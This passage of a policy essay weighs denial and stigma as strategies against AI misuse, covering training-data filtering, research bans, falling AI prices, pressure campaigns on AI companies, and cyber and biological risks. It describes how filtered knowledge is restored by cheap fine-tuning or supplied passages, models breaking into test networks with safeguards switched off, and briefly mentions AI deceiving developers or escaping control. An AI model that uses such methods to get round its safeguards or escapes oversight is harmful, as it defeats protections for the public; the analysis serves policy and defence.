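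AI researchers often share code publicly while they work, so reviewers would have far more to read, and researchers could bring the same free-speech challenge that Bernstein did. The limits might also restrict harmless work, as security researchers feared the rules on intrusion software would. A company avoids most of these problems when it restricts what its own staff publish, but that only protects what its rivals don't already know.

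### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

The developer of an open-weight model can try to keep know-how out of the model by removing hazardous material from the training data. Unlike training the model to refuse dangerous requests, this leaves no hidden knowledge for users to unlock.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8% of the main training data. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In a milder one, they used a small AI classifier to restore the harmless documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than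 1% as much compute as training.

Filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself when a harder format kept them from comparing the possible answers. They did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The filtering also resisted an attempt to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

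The result looks weaker when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. They also tested models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins, with almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The cost of restoring the lost ability rose with model size, but was only about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

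These sums assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. For now, the need for data and skill may protect a filtered model more than the price of computing does. It would stop many amateurs, but not a competent laboratory.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made the knowledge harder to restore by filtering medical text and periodically training the model to get worse at predicting that text. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over twenty times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone. If the same held for the model in *Deep Ignorance*, which nobody has tested, reversing the safeguard would still cost under $2,000.

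Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer dangerous questions if the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated all of the defences. A developer that hosts its own model could make use of this weakness by leaving the knowledge out of the weights and connecting the model to a specialist database only for customers it trusts.

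### Could inspectors police research?

Some researchers want an international agreement to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The agreement would have to limit research as well as chips, since better methods reduce the number of chips needed to build such AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce such limits, including interviews, short-notice inspections, resident auditors and software that scans a company's code for forbidden experiments.

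Small experiments are the main obstacle to restricting know-how. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors cannot reliably find every group of chips that small.

People are easier to find. The paper estimates that perhaps tens of thousands could advance the most capable models. Some might report on colleagues for money. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper expects a ban to make the research disreputable as well as illegal, and guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The paper calls this guess speculative, and it depends on governments enforcing the ban. Unusually, the stigma would fall on people who produce know-how instead of companies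 that sell a product.

AI itself could undo much of this advantage. Once models can do the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any experts, so there are fewer people to interview or who might talk. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also found that governments need to do significant further work before they can define which research to ban. They would have to finish before AI takes over most research, and several leading developers are trying to reach that point within a few years.

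### The arithmetic of delay

A barrier that doesn't stop a buyer may still make the buyer wait. Suppose the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year, and a control multiplies the price by *k*. The buyer must then wait for the ordinary fall in prices to cancel the increase, which takes *t* years, where *g* to the power *t* equals *k*. Taking logarithms gives:

*t = ln k / ln g*

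The longest-running measure of *g* comes from Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price fell 13-fold a year on average. Doubling the price therefore causes a delay of about three months, and raising it tenfold causes a delay of about eleven. Doubling the delay requires squaring *k*, so a two-year delay would take a 169-fold price increase.

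Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that prices fell by 71% a year after adjusting for quality, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a fall of only about 40%.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Delay if the price doubles | Delay if it rises tenfold |
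|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 3 months | 11 months |
| Roodman and Bye, when a capability is new | 75-fold | 2 months | 6 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 5 months | 18 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months | 12 to 17 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold | 7 months | 22 months |
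| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 4.5 years |

The estimates differ mainly because Zhu tracked list prices across the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score. Their measure is more relevant to denial, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model that will do the job. But test scores don't directly measure how useful a model is in an attack, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading their figures as exact. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, though the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

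The formula's full delay applies only to buyers who could not yet afford the capability without the barrier. If the barrier raises the price tenfold, a buyer who could already pay five times the original price has to wait only for the new price to halve, which takes about three months at Epoch AI's rate. A well-funded state may not have to wait at all. The value of *k* also depends on the cheapest source left open. If a control closes one source and another offers the same capability at the same price, *k* is 1 and the delay is zero.

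All these figures concern the price of using a model that somebody has already trained. Gomes points out that the steepest falls have been in this price, not in the cost of training. Estimates for training are less settled. A forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests that the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but readers disputed the estimate. The cost of training matters most until the first developer publishes a model with the capability, after which everyone else needs only enough compute to run it.

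### Fixed capabilities and a moving frontier

How long denial works also depends on whether the aim is to keep a rival behind or to keep a terrorist from a particular capability. If a country has a tenth of its rival's compute and both improve their methods equally fast, it stays behind for as long as the ratio holds. Controls aimed at a terrorist eventually stop working, because the capability takes less and less compute to reach while remaining just as dangerous.

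In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that export controls can limit who builds the huge data centres needed to train the best models, but cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanently denying people a fixed AI capability would similarly become more invasive and less effective over time.

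### Using the time

Toner instead treats the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to put more effort into adaptation alongside limits on the technology. In Toner's version, denial has the modest role of lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of new capabilities. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders can start sooner. Companies already contribute to forecasting when they test how much their models help amateurs with biological weapons.

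The open-weight lag, now a matter of months, is a rough guide to the buffer's length. That may be long enough to repair widely used software or stockpile protective equipment. It is probably too short to develop new vaccines or replace the computers that run a country's water supply, so that work has to start before the dangerous model exists.

Delay is also wasted if defences don't reach the people who need them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open-weight model worked out how to attack a popular browser by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Fixing a flaw can therefore help attackers until people install the fix, so the delay has to last until then.

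If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, and each buffer could be too short. Toner admits that adaptation might then fail, and does not offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. Societies have long adapted to dangerous tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than people.

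## Does reputational and commercial pressure change what AI companies do?

Pressure has made AI companies delete models, restrict features and give up a military contract, sometimes within days. It has worked best when somebody could cut off a company's income or block it from a country, and when the company lost little by giving way. There is much less evidence that the harm fell afterwards, because users and customers often found another supplier. No one has measured any effect on the general safety of the most capable models.

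| Case | Pressure | Response | The harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, 2025 | Loss of card payments | Banned models of real people on 22 May | Many models survived elsewhere, and deepfakes kept spreading |
| Grok, 2026 | Public outcry and threats from governments | Limited its image tool on 9 January and blocked some edits on 14 January | No comparable count exists |
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Staff protests | Said on 1 June that it would not renew the contract | Other companies continued the work |
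| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Customers deleting its app | Added limits on surveillance within days | Outsiders cannot observe it |

### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models and adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a general model, for example so that it can draw one person's face accurately. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that somebody can make an adapter from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a powerful home computer. By the end of 2024 Civitai hosted 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. In the paper's sample of about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face, 96% imitated women.

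Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people on its own pages, but it couldn't control what anyone did with a model after downloading it. The technology news site 404 Media had been reporting since 2023 that people used these models to make pornography of women who had not agreed to it, but Civitai left the models up.

In May 2025 Civitai's card processor dropped it. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for the site's currency, which they spend on generating images. On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cites new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed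 that week. But the payment companies' demand explains why Civitai banned even harmless models, and the act doesn't, because it deals with publishing intimate images and not with sharing models.

The ban fits the supplier model in the first section. Hawkins and colleagues found that the makers of celebrity models had received only about $1,500 in tips through the site. Civitai must have earned more than that from people who paid to generate images with the models, but losing card payments threatened the rest of its income too.

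Civitai later said that it had regained ordinary card payments, through the processor Stripe, for a version of its site called Civitai Green, and it credited its improved moderation. The prospect of regaining payments gives other sites a reason to comply. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival, Tensor.Art, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure.

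### Did the ban reduce deepfakes?

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Volunteers organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website listed which file was which, so anyone who knew about it could still easily get about a tenth of the deleted models. Others probably survive on private computers.

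Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes the hosting sites prohibit or restrict. New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May, the month the site banned depictions of real people. These figures don't show that the ban failed, because it came only in the last ten days of May and most of the models were for sexual images in general or for copying fictional characters.

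The same study gives some reason to think the ban made a difference. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people across eight sites, whereas Civitai alone had hosted 34,439 before. Their keyword search would have missed models with disguised names, so the true fall must be smaller. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face using terms associated with abuse, but these terms included "realistic" and "girl", so the total probably includes many harmless models.

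Reducing the number of models on public display does not necessarily reduce the number of victims. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from a request board on 4chan over six weeks in early 2026. Nearly all the sexual AI models that users shared there came through a single archive, and 63% of the models on that archive had been deleted from their original site at least once. This community could still find the models almost as easily, though the ban had made them harder to come across by chance.

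Deepfakes had also become less dependent on the models that Civitai banned. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. This comparison exaggerates the change because the earlier studies looked at sites that favoured celebrities. But newer tools can undress or animate a person from one photograph, without an adapter for that person's face, so someone who wants to abuse a classmate doesn't need Civitai's celebrity models.

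The closest thing to a controlled test concerns another site, MrDeepfakes. This large site for sexual deepfakes closed on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) predicted how many deepfake posts each of three other forums would have had without these events, using a mix of other pornographic sections whose activity had previously followed a similar path. One forum had 737 more posts a week than predicted, and 4chan's request board had 3,294 more.

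Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of stopping. Some of it probably did move, but MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, far too few to account for the rise. On one forum, the increase also began weeks before the closure. Better tools were probably drawing in new users too. The study cannot separate the effect of the closure from that of the law, but it shows that neither stopped the growth.

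### Grok and the threat of national bans

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women and children to show them in revealing clothing. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted the results publicly. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, or roughly 250,000 a day, and that 23,000 of them probably showed minors.

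On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). Fewer people could then make sexualised images of real people, but anyone willing to pay still could. Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January the company said it had stopped Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

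xAI's stronger response came after governments had acted, so it is hard to attribute to reputational damage alone. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes several countries threatening to suspend X and Grok unless the company removed the feature. Public anger seems to have worked partly by making those threats politically easy, much as the Nvidia scandal later revived chip controls. It helped that the images were public, whereas Civitai's users had mostly made theirs in private.

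A week later, Desmarais (2026) reported that a think tank had found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it sampled in mid-January. The finding does not show how many of the images were of real people, and no later count is comparable with the 3 million. The block probably reduced this kind of abuse on X, because xAI hosts Grok and controls its features, but users could still use other tools.

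### Google leaves Project Maven

The best-known case of staff pressure on an AI supplier is from 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

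Google gave up little money. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, and the company's yearly revenue had just passed $100 billion. Google expected military work to grow, but it also needed AI engineers, who were scarce and could easily find jobs elsewhere.

The Pentagon carried on with other companies. Palantir, a software firm that has always sold to militaries and intelligence agencies, became the main supplier and won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles. Staff pressure had kept one company out of some military work for less than seven years, and there is no sign that it slowed the military's use of AI.

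### The Pentagon punishes a refusal

In 2026 the pressure came from the opposite direction. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

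When talks failed in late February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it had never publicly given to an American company. The label stopped the military from using Claude and restricted defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. It worked much like the blacklisting of spyware vendors, except that Anthropic was penalised for limiting what its customer could do.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider Claude a security risk in its systems.

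The contract was small for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was about $14 billion in February. The label could do much more harm, because companies that also sell to the Pentagon might avoid Claude. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars, though it had an obvious reason to stress the damage. It still kept its two limits. A smaller company, or one that depended on government orders, might not have been able to.

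### Customers turn on OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the decision against Anthropic. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American deletions of the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled the next day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days the company amended the contract to include wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

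This is good evidence that customers can influence a large AI company quickly when a rival offers a similar product. But OpenAI kept the contract and changed its terms. It also said it had already ruled out such surveillance, so the new wording may have clarified the deal more than it changed it. Outsiders cannot check how the military uses the models.

The wider boycott had no obvious effect on OpenAI's user numbers. Organisers of the QuitGPT campaign claimed more than a million participants. OpenAI reported over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but nobody has published an estimate of how much faster.

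### Pressure over general safety

Campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks have a harder task, because they are asking companies to prevent something that has not happened. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the campaign against autonomous weapons. Landmine campaigners could point to people who had been injured, whereas opponents of "killer robots" have had to describe future harm, and governments have found it easy to call them alarmist. After more than a decade, they have not persuaded any permanent member of the UN Security Council to back negotiations outside the forum where every participating country has a veto.

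Some organisations publish scorecards that grade AI companies on safety. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. Companies sometimes fill gaps that critics point out, for example by publishing a missing policy. But no study has shown that a low grade made a company delay a model, lose customers or make its models safer.

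Companies have responded more readily to complaints about missing documents. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual report on its safety tests. After criticism, it published a short one about three weeks later. The model stayed available throughout.

Shareholders have had little success either. In 2024, a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI failed with 37.5% of the vote, a high share for one that management opposed. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the two founders hold just over half the votes, so other shareholders cannot win without them. No published evidence links an investor resolution to a change in how a company trains or releases its most capable models.

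Staff have more influence, though they don't always use it for safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Six months later Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and the company broke up his team.

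That same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take shares from departing employees who refused to sign agreements not to criticise it. Altman apologised, and the company released former staff from these agreements within days. Changing this rule cost OpenAI almost nothing and made later criticism easier. Delaying a model to test it for longer is much more expensive, and no resignation has clearly caused a company to do so.

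### Why disclosure matters

A campaign against a company needs something specific to accuse it of. Grok's images were visible to anyone, but outsiders cannot tell whether a developer ignored a worrying test result. Two American state laws partly address this problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

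A published safety framework lets critics compare what a company promised with what it did. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and the accusation did not stop the release.

Incident reports are less useful to campaigners. California keeps the reports confidential, and its yearly public summary will combine them without naming companies, so customers can't use the reports to decide which companies to avoid. The state may have good reason to keep them confidential, since a company that expects public embarrassment will be tempted to decide that an event was not serious enough to report.

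The California law also limits serious incidents to deaths, injuries, very large losses or a model deceiving its developer to escape control, so three million sexualised images would not count. Neither law covers the makers of Civitai's adapters, who are far too small.

These laws could also encourage companies to promise less. Under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a vague one is safer to publish than a strict one. Neither law requires an independent audit. Scorecards may discourage vagueness, because a vague framework can get a low grade even when the company has followed it.

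### Objections to relying on stigma

Over a billion people use AI, and most of them presumably find it useful, whereas very few people would miss landmines. A campaign that asks people to give up AI is therefore unlikely to get far. The successful campaigns asked for much less. Grok's users kept the chatbot and lost one kind of edit, and Civitai still offers hundreds of thousands of other models. Campaigners also don't always need users' support, as the payment companies showed. AI's usefulness is a much stronger objection to a campaign to stop companies building more capable models, because customers are paying for that capability.

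Warnings can also make a product more attractive. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and got far more publicity than an ordinary release would have brought. When Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview, it likewise advertised the model's hacking ability to governments and criminals. Campaigners can reduce this effect by criticising a company's conduct, such as skipping a test it had promised to run, instead of the power of its models. But anyone who warns that future AI could cause a catastrophe has to say that it will be powerful, and no one seems to have measured whether such warnings deter more customers than they attract.

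A more serious worry is that pressure drives out the most careful companies first. In a hypothetical market, three suppliers have equal shares and refuse 30%, 10% and none of the dangerous requests they receive. If the most careful one leaves and its customers divide equally between the other two, the overall refusal rate falls from about 13% to 5%. Something like this happened when Google left Maven to companies with fewer objections, and again when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic.

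Pressure works best when it is applied to all suppliers at once. Payment companies came close to doing this with Civitai and Tensor.Art, because most websites that charge their users need to accept cards. A careful company can also stay in the market and set conditions, as Anthropic tried to do, but this works only if the customer cannot easily replace it. One company's departure can still cause a delay if the remaining suppliers are clearly worse or short of capacity, though there is no evidence that it did so for long in the military cases.

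Anonymous developers are the hardest to shame because they have no brand, staff or shareholders and can return under another name. Hawkins and colleagues found one Civitai user who had uploaded 975 deepfake models. But even anonymous developers need somewhere to put their files, and the companies that host their files or handle their payments have reputations to protect. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to 424 accounts on Hugging Face, a well-known company with investors and business customers. They also found that many makers of harmful models sent users to sites such as Patreon, where they could take payment.

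Pressure on hosts can make harmful models harder to find and less profitable to make, which should discourage casual users. Large open-weight developers such as Moonshot are publicly known, but they may care less about criticism from abroad than about customers and officials at home.

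## Which strategy fits which AI risk?

Stigma is most useful against sexual deepfakes, because the companies that host the tools or process payments for them have other business to protect, and each deepfake they prevent spares someone harm. Denial is more useful against AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons, where it can delay attackers while defenders prepare. Neither strategy does much to restrain autonomous weapons, which armies want and can build from cheap parts. Preventing a loss of control over highly capable AI would require denial on a scale that no government has attempted, and governments would have to apply it to their own companies as well as to rivals.

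### Conditions for success

| Condition | Stigma works better when | Denial works better when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Campaigners can reach most of them | Few exist, and their governments cooperate | Spyware customers can turn to dozens of vendors; three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory |
| What suppliers stand to lose | They have other sales, staff or lenders to protect | Penalties cost more than a forbidden sale earns | Motorola renounced mine parts; Intellexa kept selling spyware after sanctions |
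| Value of the product to states | Governments can do without it | Buyers will not pay any price to get it | Canada gave up mines easily; Pakistan badly wanted a bomb and built one |
| Substitutes | Users can switch to something less harmful | Buyers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere | The US Army bought shells that the cluster munitions treaty allows; Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 |
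| Visibility of harm | People can see the victims and name the supplier | Inspectors can spot forbidden activity before it does harm | Grok's images were public; a large data centre's electricity use is hard to hide |
| Physical chokepoints | The company at the chokepoint cares about its reputation | Production depends on equipment or material that few companies supply | Payment companies moved Civitai; only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines |
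| Ease of copying | Copies still need a host or seller with a reputation | Copying takes scarce material or years of practice | Anyone could run a copy of PGP; Libya never enriched uranium with its centrifuge drawings |
| Failures that society can tolerate | Many, because some suppliers will ignore the pressure | Many, unless the control covers every source | Each mine that nobody lays may spare a life; one published model is available to everyone |

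These conditions come from a handful of well-documented cases, so they are only a guide to judgement. Two seem to matter most. Stigma has rarely made a supplier give up something its own government urgently wanted, and five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty once they began to want mines again. Denial has rarely lasted once people could copy the finished product, as they did with encryption software.

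How often a control can acceptably fail depends on how many people attempt the harm and how bad one success would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a control stops nine attempts in ten. If 10,000 people try to make a sexual deepfake, 9,000 of them fail, which does a great deal of good. If ten groups seek help with a biological weapon, the chance that at least one gets that help is about 65%. Halving the number of groups that try would cut the chance to 41%, which is one reason a taboo on the weapon itself still matters.

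### Sexual deepfakes and abusive surveillance

Most of the conditions favour stigma against sexual deepfakes. The harm is easy to understand, governments don't need the product, and many of the companies involved have other business they could lose. Civitai banned models of real people because it wanted to take card payments again, and xAI restricted Grok more tightly after countries began to block it.

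Denial also works when a company runs the tool on its own machines, since the company can refuse a whole category of request. Chip controls can't deny this capability, because a powerful home computer is enough to make an adapter for one person's face.

The best targets for stigma are probably the services that generate a fake nude from a single photograph, because their users need no technical skill. These services have to advertise, rent servers and take payments, and each activity involves a company that campaigners can name. Campaigners have much less influence over people who run a downloaded model at home and share the results privately. Laws against publishing the images still apply to those people, whichever tool they used.

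Abusive surveillance meets fewer of the conditions. The customer is usually a government, the victim may never find out, and a specialist vendor such as Intellexa has little other business to protect. But AI may change who the suppliers are. A government that has collected millions of messages can use a general-purpose model to read them. The developer of such a model also sells to offices and schools, so it has more business to lose than a spyware company. OpenAI added wording on surveillance to its Pentagon agreement within days of customers deleting its app.

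A government that loses its supplier can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company can see what it is doing. Chip controls might limit the scale of its surveillance for a while, because reading a whole population's messages takes far more compute than reading one dissident's. Falling prices will weaken that limit, and chip controls won't stop the government from reading the one dissident's messages.

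### AI-assisted cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these, a small and weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, on a network with stronger security and no way in left on purpose. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into this network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

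The attacks were also cheap. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. One run took little more than five hours and cost about $50. At those prices, a control that made the attack ten times as expensive would hardly deter a criminal gang, so it matters much more whether the gang can get the model at all.

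AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results are therefore a better guide to what someone could do with stolen weights than to what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get round its hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

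Real attackers often use cheaper models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software designed to test an organisation's own defences with cheap open-weight models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

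Withholding the best models would not have stopped the attacks that relied on open-weight models, but for now it keeps most attackers from being able to break into well-defended networks. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed what appears to be AISI's easier simulation in July, three months after Mythos Preview. Open-weight models may take longer to complete the harder one, but defenders would be unwise to assume it will take years.

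The NCSC's findings support Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue for resilience instead of nonproliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that attempts to keep AI in a few hands will become harder to enforce as more people learn to build it. Such attempts would also leave society dependent on a few companies, so one company's mistake could affect everyone. They would put more effort into defending the places where attacks do damage. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

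AISI's test is harder for them to explain. The simulated network followed many recommended security practices, a specialist company helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, yet GPT-6.2 Astra got in every time. The NCSC finds that AI attack tools are still easy to detect, so active defenders might have done better, but it warns that future tools may be harder to detect. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

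Resilience therefore looks like the better long-term policy, with denial protecting defenders while they catch up. Defenders can repair software quickly when they have the tools. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that volunteers and companies working on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone.

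Restrictions on access also need to leave legitimate users with a permitted alternative. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using banned AI tools. Monitored alternatives, such as subsidised access to a supervised cloud service, could keep more of this use auditable. Gomes would go further and leave model weights open, relying mainly on safeguards in the chips that run them.

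Stigma is less useful against hacking, because criminals do not mind disapproval and illegal resellers hide their names. Shaming developers of attack software would also hurt the security teams that use it to test their own networks, as the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software threatened to. Stigma would work better against cloud companies that keep serving known attackers and software makers that leave serious flaws unfixed for months, because their customers could leave.

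### Help with biological weapons

A biological attack could kill so many people that denial has to be unusually complete. Fortunately, very few people want to carry one out, and countries have banned biological weapons since the 1970s.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their version of nonproliferation for this kind of threat. They want to keep weaponisable capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they argue that all countries, including rivals, share an interest in this. They do not propose to keep AI from everyone or to rely on denial to restrain China. Their plan combines chip tracking, security for model weights, and safeguards in the models themselves.

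Chip tracking is the plan's weakest defence against a biological attack, because a terrorist needs only one capable model and enough chips to run it. Protecting model weights and limiting open release matter more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* finds that both are essential to most plans for restricting AI. It reports that securing weights needs significant further work, but that there is no technological obstacle to limiting open release, which would mainly require governments to agree to do it.

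Stigma could help the leading open-weight developers agree on safeguards, because they are identifiable companies and no company wants to be known for helping a terrorist start an epidemic. Campaigners could ask them to test whether a model can help with weapons before publishing it, and to leave hazardous biology out of the training data. These are much smaller concessions than giving up open release. But a single developer that ignored the norm could defeat it, and a competent laboratory could put the filtered knowledge back into a model.

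Officials also need to know which models are dangerous. Gupta and Reddie want governments to regulate what AI can do instead of how much compute went into it. They point out that a common test measures what a model knows about weapons. They would test whether it can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way of making one. Researchers have already shown that AI built for drug discovery can generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds. This example involves chemical weapons, not biological ones, but it shows that a rule covering only the largest models would miss some dangerous systems.

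However much an attacker learns from a model, they still need biological material, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious orders, and laboratory skill takes time to learn, as centrifuge engineering does. A published model removes neither obstacle completely. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach implies strengthening these later barriers, which would also hinder attackers who never use AI.

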